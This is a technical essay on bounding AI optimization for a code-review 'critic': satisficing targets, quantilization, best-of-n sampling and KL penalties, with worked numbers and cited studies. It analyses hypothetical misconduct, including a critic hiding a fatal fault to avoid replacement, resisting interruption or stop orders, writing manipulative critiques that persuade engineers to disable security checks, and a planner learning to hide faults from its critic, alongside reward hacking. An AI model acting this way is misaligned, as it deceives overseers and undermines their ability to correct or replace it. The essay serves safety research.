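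Let M be the total value of the minor faults in a change. If the change also has a fatal fault, the target has to be higher than M, or the critic can stop without finding it. If there is no fatal fault, a target higher than M gives the critic a reason to invent something. So to set the target, the company would already have to know whether the change has a fatal fault, which is what the critic is supposed to find out.

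Simon faced a similar difficulty in his example of selling a house. The best acceptance price on any day equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting, and calculating that requires almost complete knowledge of future offers. A critic's stopping point should likewise depend on what it is likely to find by reading further, regardless of how many points it already has.

The company could therefore set a target for how thoroughly the critic searches. When the things that matter have no common measure, such as the salary and climate of a new job, Simon allowed a separate minimum for each. A critic could likewise have one minimum for routine checks and another for tests of serious failures, such as duplicate refunds, so that points for style couldn't make up for a skipped payment test.

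Another option is to set a limit on the remaining risk. Suppose 4% of changes contain a serious fault, and each of several independent checks would expose it half the time. The chance that a fault remains is about 2% after one clean check, just over 1% after two, and about 0.5% after three. If the limit is 1%, the critic has to run three checks, which would together catch 87.5% of serious faults. It can meet this target on good work as well as bad, and inventing a fault doesn't help.

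This target requires knowing how common serious faults are and how well each check works. The company can measure the checks by planting faults. It should also calculate the remaining risk itself, because a critic that did so could finish early by underestimating it. The limit also has to fall as the planner improves. If only 0.9% of changes contained a serious fault, a critic with a 1% limit could approve every change without reading it.

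Dima and colleagues offer a way to state such a target directly, as an aspiration that can set a minimum probability for a wanted event and a maximum for an unwanted one. If 4% of changes have serious faults, a checking power of 90% at a false-alarm rate of 5% means that at least 3.6% of all reviews should end in a real catch and at most 4.8% in a false alarm. The algorithm guarantees this only if the critic can achieve both figures at once. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, but a critic can't see whether a fault is there. The critic would have to work from its evidence so far and accurate probabilities for each further test's result.

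### How hard a critic tries and how far ahead it looks

A target limits how hard the critic optimizes but doesn't stop it from looking far ahead. Suppose the company sets a target of 100 points for the critic's whole career, and the critic normally earns 5 points per review. After 12 reviews it has 60 points and needs to stay for eight more. It then finds a fatal fault worth 10 points, but reporting it would create a 30% chance of immediate replacement. If it reports the fault, it expects to finish with 70 + 0.7 × 30 = 91 points. If it keeps quiet and stays, it reaches 100, so only keeping quiet meets the target.

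Once the critic has its 100 points, it has no reason to stay, but it has no reason to check anything either. If the company can take points away when customers find missed bugs, the critic also has a reason to stay and protect its total.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a maximizer that also has little left to gain. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its designers make it believe a very large loss is possible. After a long run of high rewards, it avoids unfamiliar plans because they might bring that loss. Whenever its expected reward falls below a fixed level, the program hands control to a trusted mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all the time. They also prove that, when acting on its own, it won't cause certain simple kinds of event before a mentor has.

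This agent still values future rewards, and a critic built like it might treat its own replacement as one of the unfamiliar changes to avoid. Even if it had little to gain from staying, it could still have something to lose by being replaced. The company would have to rely on the programmed handover, because being content wouldn't make the agent willing to go.

A target that covers only one review, with no reward afterwards, avoids this problem. Episodic rewards still give a critic a motive to avoid being interrupted during a review. The target weakens that motive, because a critic that has already reached it loses nothing if an engineer orders it to stop halfway through. Until then, the critic still has a reason to delay stopping, and a higher target makes that period longer.

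## Quantilization: limiting how far a critic departs from a trusted reviewer

A satisficing critic may reach its target in any way that works, including ways that no careful reviewer would consider. Quantilization keeps the critic away from bizarre options by restricting it to what a trusted reviewer might plausibly write, then picks one of the options that score well. Jessica Taylor introduced quantilization in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI safety. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of her work, describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

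### Sampling from the best fraction

The company needs a score U(a) for each possible critique a, and a *base distribution* D, where D(a) is the probability that a trusted reviewer would write that critique. A q-quantilizer ranks the critiques by score and samples one from the top fraction q, with probability proportional to D(a). At q = 100% it copies the reviewer. As q approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring critique that the reviewer could write.

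The company could approximate this in four steps:

1. It trains a model to imitate trusted reviewers.
2. The model writes 1,000 critiques of the refund change.
3. A program scores them and keeps the best ten.
4. The program files one of the ten at random.

Here q is 1%. Each critique in the top 1% becomes 100 times as likely as it was under D, and each critique below the cut gets a probability of zero. A critique that straddles the cut lands somewhere in between. For every critique, then,

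Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q,

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Now let h(a) be any harm the score leaves out, such as misleading the engineer, and assume it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all critiques gives

average harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × average harm under D.

A 1% quantilizer therefore does at most 100 times as much harm on average as the reviewer, even if the company doesn't know which critiques are harmful. No other rule with the same cap has a higher average score, because the quantilizer puts as much probability as the cap allows on the highest-scoring critiques. A maximizer has no such cap and puts all its probability on a single critique, however rarely a reviewer would write it.

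### When the guarantee holds

How small q should be depends on how much harm ordinary critiques already do. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee to show this. If the reviewer's critiques carry an average hidden harm of k, the average true value of the quantilizer's critiques is at least their average score minus k / q. Suppose k is 0.01 points, and the reviewer's critiques average 1 point overall, 3 points in the top 10% and 3.5 in the top 1%. Copying the reviewer then guarantees an average true value of 0.99 points, a 10% quantilizer guarantees 2.9 and a 1% quantilizer guarantees 2.5. The 1% quantilizer's guarantee is lower because its average score is only 0.5 points higher than the 10% quantilizer's, while the average harm it could do rises from 0.1 points to 1.

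The guarantee fails if critiques can have large hidden benefits. Suppose one critique in 100 does 100 points of hidden harm and another one in 100 does 100 points of hidden good. The reviewer's average is zero, which looks safe, but a 1% quantilizer might select only the harmful critiques and lose 100 points every time. Carey proves that if hidden value has no limit in either direction, only copying the reviewer offers any guarantee. If losses have a limit but benefits don't, the best guarantee always comes from one of the two extremes, copying or maximizing. The company should therefore estimate the harm in its reviewers' critiques without subtracting the benefits.

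Quantilization suits a critic, then, if a moderate improvement on a human reviewer is enough and the reviewers already avoid the faults the score doesn't penalize. Their critiques also shouldn't have large benefits that the score doesn't measure, such as teaching junior engineers, because selecting critiques by score may lose those benefits. And the score has to separate good critiques from mediocre ones well enough to justify departing from the reviewer.

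Carey tested the method on three simple control tasks, each with a flawed score. A car earned points for being far to the right instead of for reaching the finish, and a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward. A pinball player could inflate its game score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents that maximized the score exploited the flaw in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. On the robot task, a 1% quantilizer did much better than plain imitation, but larger fractions made little difference. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks.

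Pinball was the only one of the three tasks where the theory gave a guarantee, so the poor result there is awkward. A lack of data may be part of the reason. Carey had 380 recorded pinball games, and the top 1% of those is about four. A company that learns from its reviewers' best critiques would face the same shortage unless it had a model write new critiques and selected among those.

### The same cap on finding faults

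Taylor and Carey use the cap to limit harm. They don't state how it affects fault-finding, but this can be inferred from their inequality. The inequality holds for every critique, so it limits brilliant critiques as much as disastrous ones.

If trusted reviewers would name the refund fault in 0.1% of their critiques, a quantilizer with q = 1% names it at most 0.1% / 1% = 10% of the time. It reaches 10% only if every critique that names the fault scores in the top 1%. The same limit applies to manipulative critiques, such as one that talks the engineer into switching off a security check. If reviewers would write such a critique once in a million times, the quantilizer writes one at most once in 10,000.

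| q | Ceiling for a fault that reviewers name in 0.1% of critiques | Ceiling for the same fault if they name it in 1% | Ceiling for manipulation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

Changing q moves both ceilings by the same factor until one reaches 100%. Only a better base distribution can raise the ceiling for rare insight relative to the ceiling for rare manipulation. If the company tells its reviewers to consider duplicate refunds, and they then name the fault in 1% of critiques, it can raise q tenfold, which keeps the 10% ceiling for the fault and cuts the ceiling for manipulation to a tenth.

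A quantilizer loses checking power on the faults that reviewers rarely see. Suppose reviewers would name each of 30 serious faults in at least 1% of their critiques, and each of ten others in only 0.1%. A 1% quantilizer can catch all 30 but on average at most one of the ten, so its checking power can't exceed 77.5%, however good the score is. A comment under *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end* makes the general point that nobody can ask a system for something unlikely, such as a cure for cancer, while restricting it to likely actions.

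That discussion also covers sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles, to avoid extreme options that score well only because the score is wrong. This makes sense for stacking blocks, but it would defeat the critic's purpose, since a valid report of a fatal fault should get one of the highest scores. If the 0.1% of critiques that name the refund fault rank at the top, removing the top 1% removes all of them.

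The cap does not protect against common mistakes. Suppose reviewers wrongly object to 5% of sound changes, and the score ranks any objection above approval. The top 1% of critiques would then all be objections, so the critic would object to every sound change. The score has to depend on whether each reported fault is real, as it did for critics that maximize their reward.

### Twenty critics instead of one

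Running several critics gets around the 10% ceiling. If twenty critics each find the fault 10% of the time, independently, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

The ceiling on the chance that at least one critique is manipulative rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500. In theory, a single critic with q = 0.1% does better on both counts, with ceilings of 100% and 1 in 1,000, but only if the score ranks the right critiques in the top 0.1%. The twenty critics need them only in the top 1%, so they make more sense if the company's score is unreliable.

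Only about two of the twenty reports would mention the fault, so a majority vote would discard it. If each critic also raises a false alarm on 5% of sound changes, at least one of the twenty does so on 64% of them. A person or program therefore has to check each claim separately.

The 10% also has to apply to the particular change being reviewed. If it is an average over many changes, and every critic finds the fault in the same one change out of ten and misses it in the other nine, twenty critics find no more faults than one critic does.

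### Where a planner would hide a fault

A planner rewarded more when the critic misses its faults will learn which faults the critic misses. With q at 1%, the critic can name a fault in at most 100% of its critiques if reviewers name it in 1% of theirs, 10% if they name it in 0.1%, and 1% if they name it in 0.01%. Training would push the planner toward the faults reviewers name least often, even if the planner had no information about quantilization. A critic tied to a fixed base distribution has the same weakness as the fixed critic in *RLAC*, whose tests became predictable.

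Even twenty critics have only an 18% chance of finding a fault that reviewers name in 0.01% of critiques. The company would do better to give each critic a different brief, such as time zones, permissions or what happens when a request arrives twice. If one of those briefs raises the reviewers' chance of naming the fault to 1%, the critic with that brief can find it every time. The ceiling for manipulation stays at about 1 in 500, provided the briefs don't make manipulation more common. Somebody still has to think of the right question to put in a brief, but they don't have to find the fault themselves.

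### Quantilizing one step at a time

A review takes many steps, and it is tempting to quantilize each one, since that needs far less computing than writing 100 complete reviews. But the probability of a whole review is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and each factor can grow by 1/q. After T steps the cap is

(1/q)^T.

Even mild selection compounds over many steps. If the critic keeps the better half of its options at each of 20 steps, it can make a given review up to 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as it would be from the trusted reviewer. A manipulative review with a base rate of one in a million could then happen every time. To keep the overall cap at 100, the critic would have to use a q of about 79% at each step, rejecting only the worst fifth of its options.

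The weaker cap matters only when the harm comes from how the steps combine. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* studies quantilization over many steps, assuming the hidden harm is a separate penalty at each step, and gives an efficient way to calculate the best policy. If each misleading sentence in a critique did its own damage, quantilizing the sentences separately would at most double the total at q = 50%. But a manipulative critique can consist of sentences that are each harmless, like the loan reviewer's remarks about income, so sampling complete critiques and choosing among those is safer.

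Even then, the cap applies to each critique separately. If each critique has the maximum 1 in 10,000 chance of being manipulative, a company that runs 10,000 reviews a year should expect about one manipulative critique a year.

### Best-of-n sampling and divergence penalties

Developers already use a close relative of quantilization called *best-of-n sampling*, in which a model writes n answers and a scorer picks the one with the highest score. A particular critique can be picked only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n × D(a). Best-of-100 therefore has the same cap as a 1% quantilizer. If the critique naming the refund fault always scores highest, best-of-100 picks it 9.5% of the time, compared with 10% for the quantilizer.

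*Quantilizers and Generative Models* doubts that the gain justifies the extra computation. Choosing the best of 100 samples gives log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of selection, and each further bit requires twice as many samples. The essay also warns that a language model can imitate more than careful reviewers, so the more samples the company draws, the likelier it is that one of them imitates a deceptive AI posing as a reviewer. A commenter considers an unsafe base distribution a bigger problem than the statistical trade-off, and suggests training a second model on the selected outputs to avoid the extra computation.

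Reinforcement learning usually limits departure from a reference model with a penalty. The standard objective, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it, is to maximize

average of r(a) − β × KL(π ‖ D),

where r is the score and π is the trained critic's distribution. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(a) / D(a)) over the critiques that the trained critic writes. The best policy under this objective multiplies each D(a) by exp(r(a)/β) and rescales the results to add up to one.

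*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example with three possible outputs. A good one has a base rate of 49%, a true quality of 0.9 and a score of 0.62. A mediocre one also has a base rate of 49%, with a quality of 0.6 and a score of 0.48. The third is a hack with a base rate of 2%, a quality of 0.4 and the highest score, 0.64. Working the example through for several settings of each method gives these results:

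| Method | Chance of the hack | Average true quality |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base distribution | 2% | 0.74 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 4% | 0.82 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.03 | 7% | 0.86 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |
| Quantilizer, q = 50% | 4% | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Quantilizer, q = 2% | 100% | 0.40 |

Both methods improve quality when the company applies them mildly but ruin it when applied more strongly. The company can't find the turning point from the scores alone, because the average score keeps rising even as quality falls.

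Quantilization guards against rare disasters better than a limit on KL does. KL is an average, so a critic can stay within the limit while making one rare critique far more likely than it would be under the reviewer. A 1% quantilizer makes no critique more than 100 times as likely as the reviewer does, which also keeps its KL to at most ln 100, or about 4.6. But another policy with a KL of 4.6 could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million critique to 38%, while the quantilizer could raise it to only 0.01%.

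### Whether such limits curb reward hacking

Experiments with best-of-n show the same rise and fall as the three-output example. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that performance can decline once n passes a threshold. In their tests on school mathematics, accuracy rose and then fell as they drew more samples, while the selected answers still scored highly with the reward model. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites work by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the preference labels were noise, about the level of disagreement among human annotators, and performance fell once n exceeded 16, which corresponds to a q of about 6%. With a scorer that noisy, a 1% quantilizer might be too aggressive.

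*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that true reward may also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall first and then recover. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), choosing from the top fraction remains useful if extreme scores mostly reflect extreme quality, but becomes useless or harmful as the scorer's extreme errors grow more common. This risk is another reason to have a program check the critic's claims where possible.

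Huang and colleagues also offer an alternative that doesn't get worse as n grows. It uses rejection sampling, which accepts or discards each sample at random according to a rule, and stops chasing higher scores beyond a point that the developers set. Yet they prove that no selection method can escape a poor base distribution. In the worst case, every method loses at least

¼ × √C × ε

compared with an ideal critic. Here ε is the scorer's typical error on ordinary critiques, and C measures how much more often the ideal critic writes its critiques than the reviewers do. For a critic that always names a fault which reviewers name 0.1% of the time, C is 1,000. With an ε of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the unavoidable loss is about 0.16. If reviewers named the fault 1% of the time, it would be 0.05.

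KL penalties during training have a weaker record. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to score well with a judge built on Qwen3-14B, using penalty strengths from 0 to 0.1. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every strength. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results from steering training toward regions where small changes in the model's weights barely affect the reward, because reward models tend to be more accurate there. Periodically resetting the reference model also helped training reach those regions. For a critic, though, each reset moves the reference model away from the human reviewer. If the company let a critique become up to ten times as likely between resets, a rare critique could be 1,000 times as likely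 after three such periods.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) changes the score instead, marking down answers that look unlike the model's typical ones. A critic's best insight may also look unusual, so this could reduce its ability to check work, as a cap could. Removing bad critiques from the base distribution avoids that problem. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a second model, while the first is still learning, to find low-scoring outputs that the first is fairly likely to produce. But a manipulative critique would get a high score, so the search would miss it unless the company used a separate score for manipulation.

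Some theory supports limiting how far an agent optimizes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a capable enough agent maximizing a flawed reward will cause catastrophe unless the reward contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. An agent that stays close to a baseline distribution can use the same flawed reward to do better than the baseline.

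*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to set the limit from data. The company would label a sample of the trusted reviewer's critiques as acceptable or not and state the failure rate it can tolerate. The procedure then starts near the trusted reviewer and raises a cap on the likelihood ratio for as long as the estimated failure rate stays within that tolerance. This cap has the same role as 1/q in quantilization. When Prinster and colleagues applied the procedure to designing biological molecules, a moderate limit sometimes improved the results, because the system wasted fewer trials on designs that wouldn't work.

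This should work for common failures such as false alarms, but not for rare manipulation. If the company labels 1,000 trusted critiques and finds no manipulation, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, which a 1% quantilizer could raise to 30%. Confirming a rate of one in a million would take about three million critiques. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists quantilizers among its options for limiting optimization. It notes that most of these options remain untested in frontier systems and names only MONA as an exception.

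### The critic's wish to keep its post

Quantilization limits how much more often a critic resists replacement than the trusted reviewer would, but it doesn't change the critic's reason to resist. The limit works best for drastic acts, because almost no human reviewer would copy the review software to another machine or start a helper with orders to maximize its score. For this reason, MIRI expects a quantilizer to avoid seizing resources or handing its decisions to a maximizer, even where doing so would score well.

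Milder forms of self-protection are ordinary human behaviour. If reviewers praise their own record in 1% of critiques and self-praise raises the score, a 1% quantilizer can praise its own record every time. Reviewers leave out the refund fault in 99.9% of critiques, so the cap never prevents a critic from staying silent about it to protect its post. The company therefore still needs a score that counts nothing after the review ends. It could also collect the base critiques from reviewers who don't depend on renewal, and delete any self-praise before training.

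If the base model failed to comply with orders to stop 0.8% of the time, as models did in Biyani and colleagues' coding sessions, and the score rewarded finished reviews, a 1% quantilizer could fail to comply up to 80% of the time. The company therefore shouldn't let the critic sample its response to such an order. The software that runs the critic can check the authorization and end the session itself.
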